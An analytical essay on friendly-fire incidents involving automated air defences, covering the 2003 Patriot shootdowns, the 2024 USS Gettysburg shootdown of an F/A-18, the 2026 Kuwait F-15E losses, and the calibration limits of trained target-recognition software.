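At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a British Tornado bomber, ZG710, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. Some accounts date the accident to 22 March because it was 23:48 the previous evening in Greenwich Mean Time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British board of inquiry's findings.

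The Patriot computer classifies missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The descending Tornado met them, so the battery's display wrongly showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The aircraft did not answer their IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched a Patriot missile at the aircraft.

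The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. It also thought that the Army should have limited the criteria to the threats Iraq was known to pose. The crew's training had taught them to recognise generic threats but had not focused on Iraqi weapons or on spotting false alarms.

The IFF failed on both sides. All coalition aircraft used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to use the procedure for flying without it. The battery could query Mode 4 but had never loaded the Mode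 1 codes.

The Board concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. That is true only if the Tornado could still have answered in Mode 1. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, loading the codes would have made no difference.

The battery was also cut off from the wider network because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The planners of the Tornado's return route had also not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

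The Board listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry, however, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the existing rules. Both inquiries can be right, since the British criticism was largely of the rules themselves.

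### An F-16 that fired first

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a Central Command statement reported by AP. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had feared this kind of weapon.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says that the F-16 pilot attacked the battery because he believed it was an enemy system. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, similarly says in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known whose it was. Coyle thought the pilot did the right thing.

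StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, no person decided to target the F-16. The claim remains unconfirmed, and the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention it.

Pilots already feared Patriots. The historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, describes crews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar-control aircraft to make a Patriot break its lock. In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, wrote that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003).

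### A ballistic missile that did not exist

A Patriot shot down White's F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April as he was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing him. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's inquiry, which found that one battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

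John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was lost, he writes, batteries kept their systems in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. On 2 April electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

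The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar seeker for the final approach. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18 instead. He doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

The two accounts may be compatible. Hawley regards the order to ready the launchers as equivalent to an order to fire, so an official summary could easily have described it that way. The false track might also have come from radars following the aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile paths known as "ghost tracks". Central Command's summary did not explain how two crews mistook a jet for a much faster ballistic missile, but ghost tracks would account for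 it.

If interference between the radars had produced both tracks, the second battery's report would have added little evidence, because the tracks would have shared a cause. The battleships' contacts off Kiska may also have shared a cause.

Accounts of what happened to the people involved are harder to reconcile. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which he considered unfair. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary gave no details. Perhaps a later review overruled the board's recommendation.

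### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board calls the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight hits and one probable hit. But it also found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Different air-defence systems lacked the communication links and overall design needed to share and match tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", and even the link to its own battalion was sometimes weak. The last shortfall was that the Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the nine missiles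 arrived over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

A system that rarely makes mistakes can still fire a large share of its shots in error if real targets are rare. The Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 0.005%. But they had only nine real missiles to engage, so those two friendly aircraft made up 18% of their 11 engagements. Ding gives 25%, from three incidents in 12 engagements, but this includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at.

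### Crews trained to trust the machine

Hawley thinks the Patriot's design made the accidents likely. The Patriot can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode, and a contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else would have been flying there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted almost any risk. The Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

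Hawley's early studies found the software too "brittle" to use against ordinary air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, ballistic missiles left crews too little time to approve every step, so they switched the automatic mode on. The Army was very pleased with the Patriot after that war. It then cut the operators' training and used less experienced crews, even though more automation required more expertise.

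Hawley objects that the automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence the choice of target without taking over altogether. They must watch for long periods in which nothing happens, then understand a complicated situation in seconds. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the regulations on human control.

The British board and the Defense Science Board both support him on training. His claim to have predicted the accidents is harder to assess. He wrote a warning in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened in it, but it was not published until 2005. He also says that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of errors will occur much better than how many or when. A general warning that operators will trust a machine too much is likely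 to come true eventually. His warning is consistent with research on automation bias, but the Army could not have used it to predict which battery would fire or when.

The F/A-18 case also complicates the explanation, because commanders already distrusted the system enough to put the launchers on standby. By Hawley's own account, this safeguard failed because an officer did not know or forgot what the automatic mode would do once the launchers were ready.

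### Errors built in before the battle

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy software. He contrasts his explanation with two older theories. "Normal accidents" theory holds that some failures are unavoidable in systems that have parts interacting in complicated ways and leave little time to recover. The theory of "high reliability organisations" holds that experienced people in a good safety culture can prevent most failures. Ding objects that both theories focus on what happens after a system enters service, when many of the important decisions have already been made.

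Military software has traditionally followed a "waterfall" process. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers test it near the end. Ding argues that this leads to accidents because developers produce displays and controls that are hard to use, fail to learn how soldiers will really operate the system, and leave known faults in place once changes have become too expensive. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it.

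The 2003 incidents provide some good evidence for the third point. Pilots and operators knew about the IFF problems before the war. Ding also cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational testing had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks fit the theory of normal accidents better, because they were harder to foresee.

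He draws on three other cases. The Vincennes lacked a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which one of the Aegis system's engineers had asked for in the 1970s. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's touch-screen steering had confused the crew, and the Navy had not consulted its own specialists in how people use machines. His positive example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that works closely with users. When the unit's planning tool failed intermittently during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the unit made several repairs within 12 hours.

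These cases show that bad procurement can contribute to an accident, but not how often it does. Three of the four are failures, and there is no comparison with waterfall systems that worked safely. Ding notes that Kessel Run's success covers one mission and that a mistake there would have had less serious consequences.

Dhahran fits his argument less well than he suggests. The developers did not know how long soldiers would run the Patriot, but the Army changed the software six times during the conflict, partly in response to users, and corrected the clock error within five days of receiving the Israeli data. If Skeel was right, a hurried and incomplete update helped cause the problem. Faster feedback would not have been enough without careful testing and a clear warning to the crews.

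Procurement also had little to do with the communications equipment still in transit in 2003. A better process might have produced narrower criteria and a display that warned the officer what "ready" would do, but it could not have repaired the Tornado's power supply. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further than the evidence in calling such failures design problems rather than operator problems. It proposes certifying weapons before the government awards a contract, which might expose some faults, but many would appear only once crews used the weapon in unexpected ways.

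### The case for automatic fire

Iraq did fire missiles at coalition forces. A missile travelling at a Scud's speed covers about 100 km a minute, and if several arrive together, a crew that has to approve every step may not finish in time. Hawley accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such an attack. He also warns of the opposite mistake, where operators distrust the machine and intervene so often that it cannot do its job.

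The results in 2003 partly support this argument. The Defense Science Board reported that none of the attacking ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life among coalition forces. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes the analyst Victoria Samson, who disputed the Army's claim of a perfect record, noting that its own report listed 23 Iraqi launches but only nine intercepts. The two counts do not necessarily conflict, because the Board's nine were only the missiles that threatened defended areas. The Board acknowledged that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

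After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the shot. Hawley thinks this effectively removed the Patriot from the war, because there would often have been too little time to get approval. The restriction did no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas.

The argument is strongest when many ballistic missiles arrive at once. It is weaker for nine missiles in a month, although commanders could not know in advance that no larger attack would come. It hardly applies to the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had a minute to respond and could have stopped transmitting if it feared an anti-radiation missile. This would have left the ground troops without cover against ballistic missiles only until the crew switched the radar back on.

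### Changes since 2003

The Royal Air Force recommended testing every aircraft's IFF with a control authority after take-off, and modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that the work was under way. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software and displays that gave operators more control. American and NATO forces have since moved to a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5.

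According to Hawley, the Army added checks before a Patriot could fire. It also trained operators on situations like those of 2003 and taught them how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. But by 2017 training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

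Sharing information between services also remained difficult. Colonel Tony Behrens, a career Patriot officer, later wrote that the armed forces were still struggling to make their air-defence systems and organisations work together.

It is hard to tell from the accident record whether the reforms worked. At the 2003 rate of one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, an unchanged system would have about a 5% chance of getting through 61,000 comparable sorties without an accident. A shorter run of accident-free sorties would be weak evidence of improvement. To count as evidence, the sorties would also have to take place near Patriots that were free to fire. The Air Force's restrictions may also have prevented accidents even if the software and the crews were no better.

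U.S. Central Command announced on 2 March 2026 that three American F-15s had been involved in a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait and that their pilots were safe. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compares the incident with the Patriot shootdowns but treats the cause as unknown, so the incident is not evidence that the reforms failed.

Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

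## USS Gettysburg and the aircraft it took for missiles in 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets coming in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting. One missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft, and the other passed just behind a second jet. Gettysburg's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. As with the Tornado in 2003, IFF had failed without the crew knowing. This time much of the trouble was in the ship's own equipment, so it could affect every friendly aircraft at once.

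The Navy published a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a failure to speak up aboard the cruiser. The summary leaves out the faulty equipment, which the investigation describes at length.

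### Weeks of faults

Gettysburg ran air defence for the carrier strike group, meaning the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts. The crew's two main electronic ways to recognise a friendly jet were to query it by IFF and to look for it on Link 16, over which each aircraft regularly broadcasts its identity and position.

Link 16 and IFF had both been unreliable for weeks. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 had regular outages and that the strike group did almost nothing about repeated IFF failures. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of IFF symptoms. The equipment sometimes displayed "stale" replies or failed to display replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. It also failed to match replies to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft.

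These faults were intermittent, so they were easy to overlook. Stale replies can also cause the opposite error, because an old friendly mark close to an incoming missile could make the missile look harmless.

Senior commanders were not properly informed of the faults. According to TWZ, the people on watch during the shootdown did not know that IFF was not working. The watch was changing as the jets returned, so that information may have been lost in the handover.

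### The night of 21 December

Air Force Times appears to give its times in Greenwich Mean Time, two or three hours behind local time in the Red Sea:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | American jets take off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 | Link 16 goes down |
| Just after 21:00 | Link 16 comes back |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles |
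| Almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered a cease-fire |

The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Americans expected. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* quotes an official who said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones in the air. Gettysburg's crew therefore had good reason to look for cruise missiles that night.

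They knew much less about where their own aircraft were. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. After the change, the crew's understanding of who was still flying was probably out of date.

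The three-hour Link 16 outage had ended more than two hours before Gettysburg fired, so it cannot explain the mistake by itself. But the ship lost the link at other times in the preceding hours, and the investigators cited a separate problem with the messages aircraft use to report their identity and position.

Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar on the E-2D surveillance aircraft overhead was malfunctioning. The crew probably had only a short history of each approaching track, with little to show that it had been a friendly jet all along.

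As the aircraft returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The carrier could presumably have corrected this by reporting how many jets were still in the air. Gettysburg's crew labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown" rather than "friendly", and then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

The jets' speed may have been a clue that they were not missiles. A Super Hornet on final approach to a carrier flies at roughly 70 metres per second, about a quarter of the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile. It is uncertain how much the jets had slowed by the time Gettysburg fired. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, according to the investigation, "multiple data points" should have indicated that the aircraft were friendly.

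The crew of the tanker jet watched the missile rise and thought it was meant for a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. A minute later, the crew of the other jet, which had recently taken fuel from the tanker, saw another missile heading for them. The pilot accelerated with his hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

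### Five minutes without an order

At 23:25 the strike group's staff lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what someone had identified as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. According to TWZ, people ignored or did not hear calls for a cease-fire.

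The lawyer's observation suggests that the jets' correct identity was available somewhere in the group while the cruiser was still treating them as missiles. Shared tracks are supposed to prevent this. Anyone who knew the correct identity could help only by telling the people firing, and by then they had about a minute before the next launch.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that the admiral in charge should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the other jet. That would have been hard to do in one minute. The rest of the delay is harder to excuse, because a third friendly aircraft was also at risk. Air Force Times says Gettysburg had targeted it, while Task & Purpose says only that the ship tracked it. The ship did not fire at it, but nobody on the strike group's staff had given an order that would have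 protected it.

### How a missing reply came to count against the jets

A missing IFF reply is weak evidence of an enemy, but a crew under attack may treat it as decisive. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentator reconstructs the rule in force that night as an order to shoot anything "not positively identified as friendly", with Mode 5 as the last check before firing. If that is right, the crew could fire on an "unknown" jet without finding any sign that it was a missile.

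Such a rule is reasonable only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. Let r be the probability that a friendly aircraft's reply reaches the operator, and h again the chance beforehand that a contact is hostile. A missile never replies, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that a silent contact is hostile is

P = h / (h + (1 − h) × (1 − r))

For a contact with a 10% chance of being hostile beforehand, this gives:

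| Chance that a friendly reply reaches the operator | Chance that a silent contact is hostile |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 0% | 10% |

If the crew believe the top row applies when IFF has stopped working, they will be 92% sure of something that has a 10% chance of being true. They can't tell this from the display, because a missile and a friendly jet whose reply is missing look the same on it.

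If they know that IFF is off, the bottom row applies. They can't infer anything from a missing reply, so they have to use other evidence, such as radio calls, the routes assigned to returning aircraft or the carrier's count of jets still flying. A silent failure is worse than a known one because they don't know that they need this other evidence.

Even a suspicion that IFF has failed greatly changes the chance that a silent contact is hostile. Suppose friendly replies get through 99% of the time when IFF is working, but there is a 10% chance that it is down. The overall reply rate is then about 89%, and the chance that a silent contact is hostile drops from 92% to about 50%. If Gettysburg's crew had been told about the weeks of faults, they would have had reason for at least that much doubt.

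A second system can make the mistake worse if it also fails silently. Suppose the crew thought IFF and Link 16 would each reveal a friendly jet 99% of the time, independently of each other. If neither did, the crew would be 99.9% sure the contact was hostile. With both systems down, the actual probability would still be 10%.

The belief that all the friendly jets had landed pushed the crew's estimate in the same direction. If no friendly aircraft are expected, h is already close to 100%, and the formula gives near certainty whether or not the IFF is working. The belief also made a fault harder to notice, because if the crew had expected several friendly jets and none had answered, they might have suspected their own equipment.

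A faulty IFF system is better left on, because a genuine current reply still shows that an aircraft is friendly. It would help to show operators how many known friendly aircraft have recently answered. This would reduce the problem without removing it, because an intermittent fault could begin just after a successful test.

The rule set out for the Phalanx would justify firing even if the chance of a missile were small. With two people in the aircraft and 200 lives at risk on the ship, the threshold is about 1%, so 10% would be more than enough. But the rule leaves out the option of checking first, and the investigation found that people across the strike group had enough time and information to prevent the incident.

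### The finding against the captain

The investigation concluded that Hodges made the decision to fire and that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Gettysburg's Aegis system and networks gave the crew an incomplete picture, but they did not launch the missiles on their own.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but it is not a clear case, because people who don't know about a fault have less reason to question what they see. The more serious criticism is that the crew overlooked other signs that the jets were friendly. The investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that Link 16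 and IFF were working. The crew also expected more missiles, which may have led to scenario fulfilment, as may have happened aboard the Vincennes.

The investigators blamed others as well as the captain. They wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot, and they faulted the crew for a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for firmly challenging a colleague or superior who is making a mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group. Hodges still seems to bear a large share of responsibility, because the investigators concluded that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills.

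Gettysburg had little chance to practise with the strike group, operating with it on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told the investigators that they had never had time to find out what did not work and try something else.

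This makes the finding on cohesion plausible. More practice might have exposed the IFF faults or taught the crew how the jets would return. The figures cannot show how much the extra practice would have helped, because there is no comparison with strike groups that trained equally little and had no such accident.

The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The Navy's later actions are more consistent with a malfunction having contributed. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident and started 15 training initiatives. An official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers.

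### What the Navy withheld

In its report, the Navy blacked out the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. According to Breaking Defense, this was the most heavily redacted of the four reports on the Truman's deployment that the Navy released that day. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had acted against "all the operators involved". The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports him saying that such action could range from removing a sailor's qualification to stand watch to proceedings under military law. He felt no obligation to publish the results.

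Why Hodges left is unclear. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the public report does not specify whether the Navy fired him for cause. The redactions also make it hard to judge whether the Navy has corrected the weaknesses it found among senior staff.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

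On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. Many people took that phrase, "Kuwaiti air defenses", to mean a missile battery on the ground.

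Two days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and shot down all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that the report relied on three people familiar with initial accounts, and that TWZ could not independently confirm it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own sources, who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Central Command declined to comment during the investigation. A country's air defences can include its fighters, so the press reports do not necessarily contradict the original statement.

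Some physical evidence supports the reports that an allied fighter pilot shot down three American F-15s over Kuwait. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* cites TWZ's observation that one F-15E fell with its tail fins destroyed and its engines burning. Such damage fits a small missile fired from behind better than a large one launched from the ground. A heat-seeking missile doesn't need radar, so the American crews might have had no warning. However, video of a falling aircraft cannot establish who shot it down.

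The Kuwaitis, like Gettysburg's crew, were expecting an attack. Shortly before the shootdown, Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six American soldiers at an operations centre in a commercial port. According to Aktuálně.cz's summary of the *Journal* report, investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the F-15Es' planned routes and whether the two sides could communicate. They were also considering interference from the many radars and jammers in use.

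If IFF or the shared flight plans failed, three jets flying together could all have looked hostile for the same reason. A pilot who misidentified one could easily have misidentified the others, so one error could explain all three losses. The incident took place at about seven in the morning, and a pilot close behind an F-15E might have been able to recognise it by eye. It is not known whether this pilot was close enough or tried.

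No final findings seem to have appeared by early October 2026. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the losses as Kuwaiti friendly fire. The story was about one of the pilots, who was shot down again by an Iranian surface-to-air missile about a month after the friendly fire. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data also listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses. The data show how the United States classifies the losses, but they don't explain why the Kuwaitis fired.

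Some commentators have connected the shootdown with artificial intelligence. Three days after it happened, New Lines Magazine presented it as a warning about AI systems. At the time, the American defence secretary and the AI company Anthropic were in dispute over fully automated weapons. The connection is unproven, and no official source appears to support it. If the press accounts are right, a pilot chose to fire. Software could still have given him a wrong identification, but a broken IFF or an unshared flight plan would explain the mistake without any AI.

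## Target recognition by trained software

The Phalanx and the Patriot compare a track with criteria that people wrote down, such as a range of speeds. Many newer anti-drone weapons instead recognise targets with a model trained on examples. Engineers collect thousands of images or radar returns and label each one "drone", "bird" or "helicopter". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Small drones are a large part of the reason for the change, because they fly low and slowly and are hard to tell from birds by speed and course. A camera can often tell the two apart by shape.

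The British board that investigated the Tornado shootdown could examine the Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad. A trained model has no list of criteria to examine. It may contain millions of numbers, and no single one stands for a wing or a rotor. Engineers find out which objects the model misidentifies mainly by testing it, so they can easily miss a weakness that appears only in conditions they did not test.

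### From an image to a firing threshold

A camera image reaches the computer as a grid of brightness values. The model multiplies and adds these values in many successive layers and produces one raw number for each label. Radar returns go through a similar process, though the input may be the pattern of frequencies that a drone's spinning rotors add to the echo. With two labels, the software commonly turns the raw numbers into a score:

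score for "drone" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a is the raw number for "drone" and b the raw number for "bird". If a exceeds b by 2.94, the score is 0.95. The weapon compares the score with a threshold that its designers or crew have set. If the threshold is 0.9, the object counts as a target, and the weapon fires or requests an operator's approval, depending on its mode.

The scores look like probabilities because the formula makes them add up to 1 across all the labels, whatever the raw numbers are. If an engineer halved a and b, the model would choose the same label for every object, but the 0.95 would become 0.81. The model also has to divide the whole score among the labels it has. If these are only "drone" and "bird", the model has to label a stray balloon as one or the other, and it may give that label a high score.

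### When a score of 0.95 means 16%

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. To check this, engineers can take 1,000 test images that scored about 0.95 for "drone" and count how many show drones. If 950 do, the model is calibrated at that score, but if only 800 do, it is overconfident. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern neural networks, the usual kind of model for images, tend to be overconfident. Dividing the networks' raw outputs by a suitable constant corrected much of the error.

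Even a calibrated model can mislead its users if drones are rarer in the field than in the test. Suppose that half the test objects were drones and half were birds. If s is the score and h is again the base rate, here the share of drones among the objects a weapon actually meets, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an object is a drone:

P = (s × h) / (s × h + (1 − s) × (1 − h))

This assumes that drones and birds look the same in the field as they did in the test.

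| Share of objects that are drones | Chance that a score of 0.95 is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

To be 95% sure when 1 object in 100 is a drone, the crew would need a threshold of about 0.9995. A calibrated model is wrong on about 1 in 1,900 test images with that score, so engineers would need many thousands of high-scoring images to check it. Engineers can make the software correct for h, the share of objects that are drones, but h can change within minutes when an attack begins.

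Taking more pictures improves recognition less than one might expect. A camera may record 30 images a second, but a bird that looks like a drone in one image will probably look like one in the next, because the images share a cause of error. The same may have been true of the ships' radars off Kiska.

### Angles, snow, tyres and false positions

Trained software can fail to recognise targets that look different from its training examples. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental model that had learned to recognise a missile from one sensor at one slanting angle. When testers changed the conditions, it was right about 25% of the time, while its own scores implied about 90%. Ordinary image classifiers have the same weakness. In a 2019 study, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer-generated objects such as buses and found that the classifiers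 mislabelled them in 97% of possible poses.

Weather has a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while the accuracy of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, was about 60%, and under 30% in snow. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) still gives Maven's accuracy as roughly 60%. If this is the same measurement, it is at least two years old, and newer models may be considerably more accurate.

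Camouflage remains a problem at the front. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are "still camouflaged". He makes attack drones, and his figure covers missed targets rather than false ones, but an enemy can exploit both errors. Russian crews have laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers, which an American military technology official said in 2024 makes it hard for image models to recognise an aircraft. Russia also sends cheap Gerbera drones, built largely of foam and plywood, alongside its armed ones so that defenders waste ammunition on them.

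False position signals can mislead software without fooling its image recognition. Most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. In June 2021 somebody produced false broadcasts that placed a British and a Dutch warship close to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a harbour webcam showed both ships in Odesa. Software that combined the broadcasts with other data could have identified the ships correctly but put them in the wrong place. A radar or camera can expose the error because it doesn't rely on the broadcast.

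### Two turrets and an interceptor drone

The American company Allen Control Systems makes Bullfrog, a turret that aims an ordinary machine gun with cameras and trained software. The company says Bullfrog can bring down small drones cheaply with a few bullets, and demonstrated the turret at a Pentagon event in 2024. A person approves the shot, though the company has said the turret could fire without approval if the government wanted that.

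Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret, which a state fundraising campaign presented in May 2025, uses a heavy machine gun against Shahed-type attack drones. Its backers say that it finds, follows and shoots at targets with almost no human involvement, and that a prototype shot down four drones. This count does not show how often the turret missed or aimed at the wrong thing.

Merops, an interceptor drone from a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, went to Poland and Romania in late 2025. Its crew launches it towards a target, and onboard software can complete the approach if jamming cuts the radio link. The launch may therefore be the last certain chance for a person to approve the attack. American officers have credited Merops with downing more than 1,000 Russian drones over Ukraine.

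These claims come from makers, backers and users, and nobody seems to have published a rate of false identifications from an independent test of any of the three. Ukraine is also an easy test of recognition because it has closed its airspace to civil flights, so during a raid most slow, propeller-driven aircraft are either Russian drones or Ukraine's own. Near a working airport in peacetime, the same software would mostly detect birds, hobby drones and light aircraft.

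### An old record and a school at Minab

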